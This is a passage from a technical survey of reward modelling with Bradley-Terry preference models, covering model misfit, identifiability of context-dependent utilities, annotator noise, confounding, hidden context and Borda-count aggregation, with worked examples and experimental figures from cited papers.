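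A wins both of its comparisons, but with equal weights the fitted model ranks B first and gives A only a 47% chance of beating B. The fit matches each response's total wins, and B has more wins than A because it beats C so often. If the data compare A with B twice as often as they compare the other pairs, A ranks first, with a 52% chance of beating B. So when the model is false, its ranking can depend on which comparisons the data include, even if preferences stay the same.

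Frauen and colleagues fit utility differences to log-odds by squared distance, counting every pair equally. The target of this fit doesn't depend on the comparison frequencies, which is an advantage, but in this example the fit also wrongly puts B first.

Pukdee and colleagues tested the projection result on artificial data with 16 contexts and 16 responses. They generated preferences from a known utility, then made a second version by adding small circular preferences (A over B, B over C, C over A). These don't change any response's expected wins, so the closest Bradley-Terry model stays the same, even though it no longer fits the preferences exactly. The table gives averages over five runs. The utility error is the root-mean-square distance from the known utility, and the probability error is the average absolute error over pairs.

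| Data | Triplets | Utility error | Probability error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model true | 128 | 0.242 | 6.9 points |
| Model true | 131,072 | 0.098 | 2.8 points |
| Model false | 128 | 0.253 | 10.2 points |
| Model false | 131,072 | 0.073 | 6.6 points |

The estimated utilities approached the same target in both versions, as the theory predicts. The gap in probability error persisted, at 3.3 points with 128 triplets and 3.9 points with about a thousand times as many. However, the experimenters chose how strong the circular preferences were, so these figures can't be used to estimate the misfit in real data.

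Xing examined Chatbot Arena votes on pairs of language models. After dropping ties and rarely compared pairs, 15,001 votes on 32 models remained. The part of the log-odds that no single utility per model can represent made up 4.2% of their weighted squared size. Sampling noise alone would produce 2.5% on average and would reach 4.2% less than 1% of the time. The misfit is therefore probably real, though the evidence weakens to $p = 0.06$ when ties count as half a win for each model. It is also small. After correcting for noise, Xing roughly estimated the loss at 0.0013 bits per vote, compared with the one bit in a coin flip.

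These votes come from many different prompts and users, and pooling over contexts can cause misfit by itself. The result is therefore evidence against giving each model a single utility, but a utility that depends on the prompt might still fit.

### Assumptions about annotators' errors

The projection result holds without any theory of how people judge, but arguing that the model is true requires one. Sun and colleagues propose a theory, described earlier, in which annotators add personal biases to fixed utilities. The difference between two biases follows the same standard logistic distribution for every context and pair.

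An annotator with biases $b$ towards $y$ and $b'$ towards $y'$ picks $y$ when $r(x, y) - r(x, y')$ exceeds $b' - b$. A standard logistic variable falls below $t$ with probability $\sigma(t)$, so if $b' - b$ is standard logistic, the annotator picks $y$ with probability $\sigma(r(x, y) - r(x, y'))$, which is the conditional Bradley-Terry formula. If $b' - b$ were normal instead, the same steps would give Thurstone's model.

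Sun and colleagues make the logistic assumption consistent by using independent Gumbel biases that all have the same spread, so the difference between any two biases is logistic. The A–C difference must equal the sum of the A–B and B–C differences. That sum can be logistic, even though the sum of two independent logistic variables isn't, because the A–B and B–C differences both contain B's bias and so aren't independent.

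The model allows noise to differ between contexts. If annotators are twice as noisy in one context as in another, halving all the utilities in that context restores the formula. But if the noise differs between pairs in the same context, rescaling generally can't restore it, and the log-odds around a triangle no longer sum to zero, as in Xing's example.

Preferences can even form cycles if the shape of the noise varies between responses. Suppose annotators rate three responses from 1 to 9, and each response is equally likely to receive any of three ratings: 2, 4 or 9 for A, 1, 6 or 8 for B, and 3, 5 or 7 for C. All three responses average 5. If the ratings are independent and the higher one wins, A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each with probability 5/9.

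*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) describes a reward model that can represent such patterns because it outputs a probability for each possible rating instead of a single number. The paper shows that Bradley-Terry is the special case in which quality follows a Gumbel distribution of fixed shape. The more flexible distribution is meant for responses that divide annotators into two camps, which a single-peaked distribution describes poorly.

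A good fit doesn't show that the noise is Gumbel, either. Hamilton and colleagues list other ways to derive the same probabilities. In one, the impression of each item follows an exponential distribution whose mean is the item's worth. Another uses no psychology and shows that, among all tables of probabilities that reproduce every item's total wins, the Bradley-Terry table has the greatest entropy, meaning that it adds the least information beyond those totals. The entropy result is a reasonable argument for using the model as a summary, but it isn't evidence that actual preferences have no structure beyond the totals.

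### Is the order of utilities enough?

Sun and colleagues argue that reward modelling doesn't need accurate probabilities. If the goal is to find good responses, they say, the learned utility only needs to rank every pair of responses in the same order as the true utility. They call this property order consistency, and it means that the learned utility is an increasing function of the true utility.

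They propose a simpler training method on this basis. A classifier predicts whether a single response won, without seeing its opponent, and the predicted log-odds serve as the utility. This method is closely related to the independence theorem. If winners and losers are independent, an ideal classifier trained on equal numbers of each would estimate $\log(p_+/p_-)$, the same utility as before. If they are not independent, a good response that mostly faced strong opponents may get too low a score.

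The paper also proves that a model which agrees with more than 85% of the annotators' votes will mostly agree with the true order. In the original sky example, novices choose the plain answer 73% of the time, so no ranking can agree with more than 73% of their votes, and the theorem does not apply. When the Bradley-Terry model is false, as in Xing's example, fitting it may not recover the order at all.

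Even if a utility gets the order right, whether that is enough depends on how the utility is then used. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) suggests asking which changes to a reward function leave the data unchanged and which leave the final result unchanged.

Choosing the best of several responses to a prompt requires only the order of their utilities, because any increasing transformation of the utilities keeps the same response on top. Some training methods also depend only on order. *InfAlign* (2024) replaces each reward with a calibrated value between 0 and 1 that reflects where the response ranks among those the original language model would write. Increasing transformations of the reward do not change this value.

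Order is not enough for the standard form of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which penalises the language model for moving away from its starting point $\pi_0$. The best attainable model under that penalty is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x, y)/\gamma},$$

where $\gamma$ sets the strength of the penalty. Adding a constant to all the utilities in a context changes nothing here, just as it changes nothing in the votes. Stretching or squeezing the gaps between utilities does change the result.

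Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, show how large the effect can be. If two responses beat a reference response 99% and 99.9% of the time, training on the Bradley-Terry utilities with $\gamma = 1$ multiplies the odds of producing the second instead of the first by about 10. If the reference is already good, a person might hardly notice the difference between the two responses. They instead train on $\log \sigma(r - r_{\text{ref}})$, the logarithm of the probability of beating the reference, which keeps the responses in the same order but reduces the factor to about 1.01.

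So accurate Bradley-Terry utilities are not automatically the right thing to maximise. But the alternative also requires a reward model that gets more than the order right, because it uses the probability of beating the reference, which can't be computed from order alone.

Combining several rewards raises the same problem. In another of Wang and colleagues' examples, one response beats the reference 90% of the time on helpfulness and 90% on harmlessness, while a second beats it 45% and 99% of the time. Their summed utilities are equal. If the two judgments are independent, the first response is good on both counts with probability 0.81 and the second with probability 0.45, so adding the transformed rewards favours the first. Each transformation preserves the order on its own property, but the combined ranking changes. In experiments combining helpfulness and harmlessness, the transformed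 rewards gave better results than the raw ones at every penalty strength tested, as judged by a separate evaluator model.

The gaps between utilities also affect how fast a language model trains. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that a reward model can rank every pair correctly and still make training arbitrarily slow. This happens when the responses that the language model is likely to write all receive nearly the same reward, because the gradient is then close to zero. Scaling up every reward widens the gaps, but normalisation, which is common practice, undoes this. Training speed still depends on how the rewards are spread among the likely responses, which a perfect ranking doesn't determine. In their experiments with language models of up to 8 billion parameters, training on an imperfect reward model with more spread sometimes worked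 better than training on the true reward.

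## What comparisons reveal about a context-dependent utility

Even if the conditional model is exactly true and people cast unlimited votes, the votes don't fully determine the utility function. In the plain Bradley-Terry model, we can add any constant to all the utilities without changing the predicted votes, and in the conditional model we can add a different constant in each context.

### A separate zero for each context

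As in the sky example, a term that depends only on the context cancels from every margin, so adding any function $c(x)$ to the utility leaves every preference probability unchanged. Zhao (2026) proves this in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on the theory of deep learning.

Nothing else is open. Suppose two utility functions $r$ and $\tilde r$ give the same probabilities for every pair in context $x$. They must then give the same margins, because $\sigma$ never takes the same value twice. Pick any reference response $y_0$. Equal margins mean that $\tilde r(x,y)-\tilde r(x,y_0)=r(x,y)-r(x,y_0)$, and rearranging gives

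$$\tilde r(x,y)-r(x,y)=\tilde r(x,y_0)-r(x,y_0).$$

The right side doesn't depend on $y$, so the two functions differ by a constant within the context. (If the comparisons in a context split into two groups with no link between them, each group has its own constant.) In *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025) also conclude that comparisons identify differences in utility between responses to a prompt, but not the absolute values.

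Here are two utility functions for the sky example. The second subtracts 3 from both of the expert's utilities.

| Reader and answer | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Novice, plain | 1 | 1 |
| Novice, technical | 0 | 0 |
| Expert, plain | 0 | −3 |
| Expert, technical | 2 | −1 |

Votes within a context cannot be used to tell the two versions apart, and each reader's best answer is the same in both. But the expert's best answer has a higher utility than the novice's best answer in the first version, and a lower utility than the novice's worst answer in the second.

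A fixed quality threshold fails for the same reason. A developer who shows only answers with utility above 0.5 could show both readers an answer under the first version, but would have none for the expert under the second. A threshold on a margin works, such as showing an answer only if it would beat some standard reply to the same question at least 70% of the time.

The difference between two average utilities doesn't depend on the constants if both averages are taken over the same mix of prompts. Suppose half of the readers are novices and half are experts. A system that always gives plain answers has an average utility of 0.5 in the first version and −1 in the second, and a system that always gives technical answers has averages of 1 and −0.5. The technical system leads by 0.5 in both versions because both systems faced the same readers, so the constants cancel. They don't cancel if the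 readers change. If a system always gives the best answer and its audience shifts from all novices to all experts, its average rises from 1 to 2 in the first version and falls from 1 to −1 in the second. A developer who tracks a reward model's average score from month to month while users' prompts change faces this problem.

A trained reward model outputs a definite number for every prompt and response. But the training loss depends only on margins, so the levels come from other sources, such as the network's design, its starting weights and any penalty on large outputs. The assumed form of the utility can also fix them. For example, the formula $-t+3et$ from the sky example gives the plain answer a utility of 0 for every reader because it has no term in $e$ alone. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) similarly points out that if people only compare poems with poems and code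 with code, the data give no basis for comparing a poem's utility with a program's.

### Comparing across contexts

To fix the levels, someone would have to compare responses from different contexts. The natural extension of the model is

$$P\big((x,y)\succ(x',y')\big)=\sigma\big(r(x,y)-r(x',y')\big),$$

in which the constants $c(x)$ and $c(x')$ no longer cancel. Suppose judges say that the technical answer is better for the expert than the plain answer is for the novice 60% of the time. The log-odds are 0.41. If the novice's utilities are 1 and 0, the expert's must be 1.41 for the technical answer and −0.59 for the plain one. One such link settles the relative level of two contexts, and $n-1$ links can settle the levels of $n$ contexts, with a single overall zero left to convention.

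A second link between the same contexts tests the extension. The utilities just computed imply that judges will rate the novice's technical answer above the expert's plain answer 64% of the time. If they don't, a single scale does not cover both readers, even if the model fits each reader perfectly when taken separately.

They may well not, because the question is ambiguous. A judge could ask how much each reader gains from the answer, or how close each answer comes to the best one possible for its reader. Adequate advice about chest pain beats a superb limerick on the first reading but loses to it on the second. Each reading could produce a consistent set of levels, but the two sets would differ. The ambiguity matters less within a single context, where the reader and the need are the same for both answers.

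*Reviving The Classics* (2025) argues that comparing responses across prompts is possible in practice if one assumes that a single scalar utility covers all prompts and that people's comparisons follow it. Its example is a prompt reworded without a change of meaning. The same responses should be helpful or harmful under both wordings, so comparing across them makes sense. The paper also grants that utility could change abruptly from prompt to prompt, in which case a utility learned on some prompts would be a poor guide to others. The rewording example is convincing, but it is the easiest case because the two prompts are hardly different contexts.

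Sun and colleagues recommend cross-prompt comparisons for a different reason. They expect annotators to make fewer mistakes on them. In their theory, an annotator orders two responses correctly with probability $\sigma(\beta\Delta)$, where $\Delta$ is the size of the utility gap and $\beta$ is the annotator's skill. If the utilities of a language model's responses to one prompt follow a normal distribution with variance $s^2$, the share of correct labels depends only on $\beta^2 s^2$, so doubling the standard deviation $s$ raises the share as much as doubling $\beta$ does. The share is 67.5% when $\beta^2 s^2$ is 1, 72.5% when it is 2, 77.8% when it is 4 and 84.3% when it is 10.

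Responses to different prompts vary more in utility, because the prompts' average utilities also differ. Sun and colleagues prove that pairing responses across prompts gives an expected utility gap at least as large, and labels at least as accurate, as pairing responses to the same prompt does. The accuracy result assumes that the utility distributions for each prompt have the same symmetric, single-peaked shape, differing only in position and width, and that accuracy rises with the gap at a diminishing rate. In their figures, accuracy rises from 67.5% to 72.5% with pairs chosen across prompts if prompt averages vary as much as responses to one prompt do. This has the same effect as doubling $\beta^2 s^2$.

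In that example, though, the whole gain comes from differences in level between prompts, and a prompt's level cancels when a reward model ranks answers to that prompt. More accurate labels of this kind therefore need not produce better choices. Sun and colleagues tested whether they do, using six language models and two datasets of prompts, one about helpfulness and one about harmlessness, with 40,000 comparisons in each setting. They had each reward model pick the best of 500 responses to each of about 2,300 test prompts, which is a choice within a context. Reward models trained on cross-prompt comparisons picked better responses.

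The advantage of cross-prompt pairs depended on how varied the responses were. The researchers took ten responses to each prompt and paired the two in the middle of the quality ranking. Reward models trained on these same-prompt pairs often selected responses no better than chance would, and cross-prompt pairs improved them a great deal. When the researchers paired the best and worst of the ten instead, cross-prompt pairs added little but did no evident harm. Randomly chosen pairs had quality gaps close to those of the middle pairs, which suggests that ordinary preference data may also lack variety. A plausible explanation is that a reward model applies the same weights to all prompts, so a clear contrast between responses to different prompts can teach it about features that also matter when comparing responses to the same prompt.

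But the annotators were existing "golden" reward models, not people, with random errors added to their choices. A golden model returns a number for any prompt and response, so its scores share a common scale by construction, and the experiment can't show whether people have one. If the golden models learned from same-prompt votes, as reward models usually do, then no human judgment ever set the level of their scores for one prompt relative to another. The results show that cross-prompt labels can be very useful when they are consistent, but it is still an open question whether people can supply consistent ones.

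### Scale and noise

Votes also leave the scale of utility open if the amount of noise may change from one context to another. Let $u$ measure how much better one response really is, and let $a(x)$ be the judges' precision in context $x$, which is higher when they are less noisy. Then

$$P(y\succ y'\mid x)=\sigma\Big(a(x)\,\big[u(x,y)-u(x,y')\big]\Big).$$

The votes determine only the product of the precision and the utility gap. The conditional Bradley-Terry model treats this product as a single quantity, the margin, which is fine for predicting votes. But it becomes a problem when someone reads the margin as a measure of how much a choice matters.

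In the sky example, the expert's margin is twice the size of the novice's. The expert may care twice as much about getting the right kind of answer, or both may care equally and the expert may judge twice as precisely. The technical answer led by 0.5 on average over an equal mix of readers, but if the expert's larger margin is due to precision, the real gaps are 1 and −1 and the two answers tie. So even comparing two systems on the same readers, which changes of levels don't affect, assumes equal noise across contexts.

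Xing points out that votes between two answers may split nearly evenly either because the answers are about equally good or because one contains a serious error that few judges notice. The Bradley-Terry model gives a small margin in both cases, and further votes of the same kind only measure that margin more precisely. Xing shows this with the Fisher information, which measures how sharply the likelihood responds to changes in the unknowns. When the gap and the precision are both unknown, a vote provides information only about their product.

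How much of the utility we can identify from comparisons depends on how freely the precision may vary. If there is one precision per context, the ratios of margins within a context are still identifiable, so we can tell from the votes that A's lead over B is twice B's lead over C. If precision can differ from pair to pair, any utilities that put each compared pair in the right order fit equally well. If each pair can also have its own bias towards one side, Xing proves that any utilities at all fit.

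Low precision also increases the number of votes needed when the only aim is to find the better response. Xing gives a lower limit on this number that applies to any method. For at most a 5% chance of error in either direction, the limit is 324 votes when the product of precision and gap is 0.1, which corresponds to a 52.5% preference. Halving the precision raises the limit to about 1,300. Giving judges more time or fact-checking tools may then be a better use of money than collecting more votes.

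Some information from outside the votes can help separate the gap from the precision. Xing analysed an existing experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 choices between two tilted bars, each time picking the one closer to a target angle. The experimenters set the angles, so they knew the true gap on every trial. The effect of a one-step gap on the log-odds ranged from 0.45 for one participant to 2.70 for another, a sixfold difference in precision. A single choice carried 0.33 bits of information about which bar was closer but only 0.0001 bits about the size of the gap, while the time taken to choose carried 0.035 bits about the size. People took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally good and 1.4 seconds at the largest gap.

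That is still very little information per choice, and judging angles is a very different task from judging essays. A long answer takes longer to read whatever its quality, so Kaufmann and colleagues compare response times only within groups of similar comparisons, such as those made by one annotator. Their training method gives larger margins to the choices that the annotator made faster. In simulations with artificial response times, it matched ordinary Bradley-Terry training with 61% to 83% of the data. But if each group contains a single context, this method can't determine the relative scale of two contexts either, because it never compares times between them.

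### Confounding and positivity

So far, the votes in a context could come from anyone, but on most chat services the person who judges the responses also wrote the prompt. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar treat this as a causal inference problem, in which the prompt and the two responses are the treatment, like a drug in a medical trial, and the vote is the outcome. Each person has a potential vote $L(x,y,y')$ on every prompt and pair of responses, equal to 1 if they would choose $y$ and 0 otherwise. The data contain this vote only for the prompts and response pairs that the person saw.

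Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give conditions under which the recorded votes still reveal how the whole population would vote. Write $X$, $Y$ and $Y'$ for the prompt and responses that a person happened to see, and $L$ for the recorded vote. Then

$$E[L(x,y,y')]=E[L(x,y,y')\mid X=x,Y=y,Y'=y']=E[L\mid X=x,Y=y,Y'=y'].$$

The first step requires **unconfoundedness**, meaning that what people see is unrelated to how they would vote. It also requires **positivity**, meaning that every combination of prompt and responses has some chance of appearing, since otherwise there is nobody to average over. The second step requires only that the recorded vote is the one the person would cast on what they saw. The margin is the log-odds of the final average.

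In their example of confounding, medical experts ask more specialised questions, which tend to draw answers full of jargon, and they also like jargon more than other people do. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of all users are experts but that experts write 90% of the specialised questions. Experts choose the jargon-heavy answer 80% of the time and laypeople 20% of the time. On specialised questions, jargon then wins $0.9\times0.8+0.1\times0.2=74\%$ of the votes. If users had received these questions at random, it would have won 50%.

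The 74% is a correct prediction for the people who usually ask such questions. But when a worried patient asks one, a reward model given only the prompt will favour jargon that four laypeople in five would reject. Assigning prompts to judges at random removes the confounding but still averages over people who disagree. Recording the judge's expertise and including it in $x$ solves both problems. The conditions then have to hold among experts and among laypeople separately, and Kobalczyk and van der Schaar call the separate version of positivity **overlap**. If no layperson asks a specialised question, overlap fails, and the votes give no information about what a layperson would want.

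Positivity is unrealistic if applied to the texts themselves, because there are far more possible prompts and responses than any dataset can hold. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar therefore apply the conditions to the texts' underlying features. These include features of the prompt, such as its topic or the type of task, and features of the response in light of the prompt, such as whether it is correct or follows instructions. They assume latent sufficiency, meaning that utility depends on the texts only through these features, and latent positivity, meaning that every combination of features can occur. Votes on other texts with the same features are then enough, even if a new text has no votes of its own.

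Prompt features matter only through their interactions with response features. In the paper's example, summaries should be more concise than creative writing, but either can be too short or too long. Suppose conciseness $z$ runs from 0 to 10 and utility is $-0.1(z-\gamma)^2$, with the ideal $\gamma$ at 8 for summaries and 3 for stories. A response at 7 then has 1.5 more utility than one at 4 if the task is a summary, and wins 82% of the time, but has 1.5 less if the task is a story, and wins 18% of the time. To learn this, a reward model needs long and short versions of both, so latent positivity fails if the language model only writes terse summaries and expansive stories.

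### Experiments on correlated data

In practice, features are often correlated but still separable, and Kobalczyk and van der Schaar measured how much this correlation degrades reward models. They took responses from UltraFeedback, a dataset that scores each response from 0 to 5 on several qualities, and defined the true utility as one quarter truthfulness plus three quarters instruction-following. They built four training sets of 15,000 pairs, in which the correlation between the two score differences was 0, 0.3, 0.6 or 0.9. They trained the reward models on the texts and the winners, without the scores.

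On new pairs like the ones in training, accuracy hardly changed, falling from 69.3% at zero correlation to 67.6% at 0.9. On pairs in which one response was more truthful and the other followed instructions better, accuracy fell from 64.5% to 57.8%. These pairs were harder even at zero correlation, so the correlation accounts for a drop of about 7 points. At a correlation of 0.6, close to the 0.63 in UltraFeedback as a whole, accuracy on these pairs was 59.7%.

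When two qualities are positively correlated, fewer pairs of responses show how to trade one quality against the other. If one response is better on both, any positive weights pick it as the winner, so only conflicting pairs, where each response is better on one quality, reveal the relative weights. For normally distributed differences with correlation $\rho$, the share of conflicting pairs is $\tfrac12-\arcsin(\rho)/\pi$, which is 50% at zero correlation and 14% at 0.9. Unlimited data would solve this problem, since every combination still occurs.

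A second experiment added confounding between the judge's objective and the type of prompt. In the HH-RLHF dataset, annotators judged helpfulness when the prompt was an ordinary request for help, and harmlessness when it was an attempt to elicit a harmful answer. An extended version adds synthetic labels for each type of prompt under the other objective. This let Kobalczyk and van der Schaar vary the share of comparisons that kept the original pairing, from 50% (no confounding) to 100%. Each training set had 30,000 comparisons, half for each objective.

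They trained three kinds of reward model, all of which were given the objective. The first took it as an extra input. The second computed one shared set of features from the text and passed it to a separate output for each objective. The third was an adversarial version of the second that also penalised the shared features if another network could predict the objective from them. This was meant to stop the features from encoding the type of prompt instead of the qualities people care about.

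| Prompts that match the objective in training | Extra input, mismatched tests | Separate outputs, mismatched tests | Adversarial, mismatched tests | Adversarial, matching tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60.0% | 62.9% | 63.7% | 66.3% |
| 80% | 56.7% | 58.6% | 61.3% | 67.9% |
| 90% | 55.9% | 56.3% | 58.9% | 68.4% |
| 100% | 54.9% | 53.8% | 53.5% | 68.4% |

With no mismatched examples in training, all three models did little better than guessing on mismatched tests, and the adversarial one did worst. Their designs could not make up for the missing data. Making 10% of the training examples mismatched raised the adversarial model's accuracy by 5.4 points, more than half the gain from complete randomisation, but raised the simplest model's accuracy by only 1 point.

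As the confounding got stronger, accuracy on matching prompts rose slightly, as the last column shows. This is a concern for the usual way of evaluating reward models, because a developer who tests on held-out original data would see only that rise. The experiment is somewhat artificial, since the labels for mismatched prompts were synthetic and the models knew each judge's objective, which real systems rarely record. Without that knowledge, the developer has to infer the objective from a mixture of votes, which may not be possible. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar suggest asking people to explain their choices and generating pairs of responses that differ in one feature at a time.

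### When different people see different options

Confounding can also come from how the options are chosen. Fang and colleagues point out that statistical work on Bradley-Terry usually assumes that items are chosen for comparison independently of their utilities. Online services often break this assumption on purpose by showing people things they are likely to want.

Tomlinson, Ugander and Benson (2021), in *Choice Set Confounding in Discrete Choice*, give an example with pets. A quarter of the population are cat people, who choose a dog 25% of the time, and the rest are dog people, who choose a dog 75% of the time. Offering a fish as well changes nobody's choice. But three quarters of the cat people see only a cat and a dog, while three quarters of the dog people see a cat, a dog and a fish. Among those offered two animals, the groups are equally large, and 50% choose a dog. Among those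 offered three, nine in ten are dog people, and 70% choose a dog. The fish therefore seems to make dogs more attractive, even though 62.5% of the whole population would choose a dog from either set.

The distortion arises only when the options depend on the person and people have different preferences. If either condition is absent, the observed shares are correct. Tomlinson and colleagues prove that when both hold, the observed shares can follow any pattern, even if each person's choices follow a fixed set of utilities.

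They found signs of this in two surveys of how San Francisco residents travel to work and to the shops. Other researchers had used these surveys to show that the available options affect how much people like each one. A model with such effects fit the work trips much better than a model without them, improving the log-likelihood by 85. Once both models included the travellers' characteristics, the improvement shrank to 20, which chance could explain ($p=0.08$). For shopping trips it fell from 96 to 29 ($p=0.36$). Confounding is likely in these data because each person's list of options came from those same characteristics. For instance, walking was an option only for people who lived within four miles, and driving only for those with a licence and a car in the household.

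Including a person's characteristics in the utility means adding them to $x$, which works if they capture everything about the person that affects the choice. Tomlinson and colleagues also describe a method that requires less knowledge of people's tastes. It weights each choice by one over the probability that a person with those characteristics would see those options, so unusual combinations of person and options count for more. This requires knowing what determined the options, and everyone must have some chance of seeing every set of options. The method also recovers only the population's average preferences, not a separate utility for each kind of person.

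The researchers tried the weights on hotel bookings from the travel site Expedia, where the search results depend on what the user asked for. A high price appeared to put people off strongly without the weights, but the effect was much smaller once they were included. A likely reason is that the site had already filtered the hotels by location and quality, so price was the main difference among the ones people saw.

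## When the context is not recorded

Preference datasets usually record the prompt and the two responses but little about the person who judged them. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term **hidden context** for any information that affects the judgment but does not reach the reward model. It may be the judge's expertise, the instructions the judge was following or a lapse of attention. The reward model still gives each response a single number, so training has to combine the hidden contexts somehow.

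### Pooling novices and experts

Suppose half of the readers in the sky example are novices and half are experts, and the data don't record which readers are which. Novices choose the plain answer 73.1% of the time and experts choose it 11.9% of the time, so the plain answer gets 42.5% of all votes. This pooled preference has log-odds of −0.30, whereas the two groups' margins, 1 and −2, average −0.5. The log-odds differ from the average margin because $\sigma$ flattens out towards 0 and 1, so the experts' stronger preference affects the pooled vote less than it affects the average margin.

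In some mixtures of readers, the average margin and the vote share point to different answers. The plain answer has a positive average margin only when more than 66.7% of readers are novices, but it wins most of the votes once novices exceed 62.2%. With 65% novices, it gets 51.7% of the votes and has an average margin of −0.05.

*The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) gives a starker case. One response has a margin of 1 over the other for 70% of people and a margin of $-M$ for the remaining 30%. If $M$ is 4, the response wins 51.7% of the votes even though its average margin is −0.5. As $M$ grows, the average margin falls without limit, but the response still wins more than 51% of the votes.

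A Bradley-Terry model can always match the pooled votes when there are only two responses, but not always when there are three. For example, suppose a third answer, written as a children's story, has a utility of 3 for the novice and −2 for the expert. In the pooled votes, the story and the plain answer tie at 50%. A Bradley-Terry model must give tied responses the same utility, so it predicts that the technical answer will do equally well against both. But the technical answer beats the plain answer 57.5% of the time and the story only 51.5%. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, prove more generally that a single Bradley-Terry model cannot represent a mixture of Bradley-Terry models. Some mixtures even produce cycles, in which the pooled votes favor A over B, B over C, and C over A.

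### Borda count

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that the usual fit to pooled votes ranks responses by their **Borda count**, the average probability that a response beats one of the others. The name comes from a voting rule that gives a candidate a point for every rival a voter ranks lower. The theorem assumes unlimited votes, spread equally over all pairs, and no restriction on the fitted utilities.

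The proof starts from the fact that each response's expected wins equal its actual wins at the maximum likelihood fit. Let $p(a \succ c)$ be the pooled preference for $a$ over $c$ and $\hat r$ the fitted utility. If we also count each response as half-winning against itself, then

$$\sum_c \sigma\big(\hat r(a) - \hat r(c)\big) = \sum_c p(a \succ c),$$

where both sums run over all $n$ responses. The right side is $n-1$ times the Borda count of $a$, plus one half. The left side rises with $\hat r(a)$ and depends on nothing else that differs between responses. So a response with a higher fitted utility must also have a higher Borda count.

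Borda count and average utility can rank responses differently, for example when there are three hidden contexts and people in each one always choose the response with the higher utility.

| Hidden context | Share of people | Utility of A | Utility of B | Utility of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 60% | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Second | 30% | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Third | 10% | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Average utility | | 1.8 | 1.3 | 0.5 |
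| Borda count | | 60% | 65% | 25% |

A has the highest average utility and wins 60% of the votes against each of the others. But B beats C 90% of the time, which lifts its Borda count above A's, so the fitted model ranks B first. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the fitted order can be wrong even when the majority prefers the option with higher average utility in every pair.

When votes contain no noise, as here, Borda count averages a response's ranks across contexts and does not depend on the distances between utilities. For example, changing A's utility in the first context from 3 to 1.1 or 300 would not change any Borda count.

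Borda count can also reward people for misreporting their preferences. If everyone in the first context falsely claimed to prefer C to B, B's Borda count would fall to 35% and C's would rise to 55%. Their favourite, A, would then come first with 60%.

The assumption of equal votes on every pair also matters. Shirali and colleagues extend the theorem to data in which some responses appear more often than others. The fit then ranks each response by its chance of beating an opponent drawn with those frequencies. In one of their examples, half the users have utilities of 6, 1 and 4 for three responses, and the other half have utilities of 3, 9 and 4. The first two responses appear equally often. Raising the third one's share of the data from 2% to 4% moves the first response ahead of the second, although nobody's preferences have changed. The top two scores are nearly tied throughout, so the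 example shows only that a reversal is possible.

Shirali and colleagues estimated utilities for different groups of respondents on 1,519 questions from Pew Research Center surveys. On 20% of the questions, changing how often each answer would appear in comparisons could change the Borda ranking, and on 9% it could change the top answer. The respondents had picked from a list and never compared answers in pairs, so these figures depend on the formula that converted their choices into utilities.

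### Average utility as the target

So far, we have judged the fit by average utility. Shirali and colleagues defend this standard by noting that votes don't determine where zero lies on each type of person's utility scale. Adding a constant to all of one type's utilities fits the votes equally well, so a sensible way of combining utilities shouldn't depend on these constants. Choosing the response whose worst-off reader is best off does depend on them. In the sky example, adding 5 to both of the novice's utilities makes that rule pick the technical answer, and adding 5 to both of the expert's makes it pick the plain one. Shirali and colleagues prove that, under weak conditions, only a weighted sum of the types' utilities (plus a constant) avoids this dependence. They then weight people equally, because any other weighting would need a special justification.

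However, the argument takes each type's scale as given. If the expert's larger margin only reflects more precise judgment, the average gives her too much weight. Borda count uses only vote probabilities and does not require comparing utilities between people.

Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot for college applicants. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, but a minority needs the information badly. Including it gives higher average utility, though leaving it out wins under Borda count. Average utility seems clearly the better rule here, but the researchers add that catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. Choosing between the two rules is partly a moral decision, which developers make implicitly when they pool votes.

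Aouad and colleagues describe more exactly who loses influence. They assume that each person's utility is a weighted sum of a response's features, and that the feature differences between the two responses follow a normal distribution. The usual fit then recovers, up to scale, an average of people's weights in which each person counts in proportion to the average variance of their choices, so the people with the clearest preferences count least. For someone who chooses one response with probability $p$, the variance is $p(1-p)$, which is 0.20 for a person who splits 73 to 27 and 0.01 for one who splits 99 to 1.

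Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the fitted order matches the order of average utilities if the hidden context adds independent noise with the same distribution to every response's utility and a mild further condition holds. This would cover lapses of attention, but not the sky example, where the reader's expertise raises the utility of one answer and lowers that of the other.

A different condition, from Aouad and colleagues, allows for such dependence. If margins are distributed symmetrically around their average, the majority on every pair favours the response with the higher average utility. For two equally large groups with margins $t+e$ and $t-e$, this is because

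$$\sigma(t+e) + \sigma(t-e) > 1 \quad \text{exactly when} \quad t > 0.$$

An equal mix of novices and experts is symmetric, so the pooled vote gives the right winner but understates the margin. With 65% novices, the mix was asymmetric and the vote gave the wrong winner.

Even with symmetric margins, the usual fit can get the order wrong, because it adds up each response's wins over all opponents. Aouad and colleagues therefore replace it with a **sign estimator**, which chooses the utility function that agrees with the most votes. They tested it on simulated people modelled on real users, without imposing symmetry. The usual fit ordered 12% of pairs differently from the average utility, and the sign estimator 8%. For utilities linear in the features, the sign estimator's error shrinks with the cube root of the number of votes, so halving the error takes about eight times as many votes. Like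 the usual fit, it sides with the majority in the 70-to-30 example, so it doesn't help a small minority with a strong preference.

### Learning a distribution of utilities

In 2023, Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed training the reward model to output a distribution of utilities for each response. One version uses a normal distribution with mean $\hat\mu$ and standard deviation $\hat s$, and predicts that $a$ beats $b$ with probability

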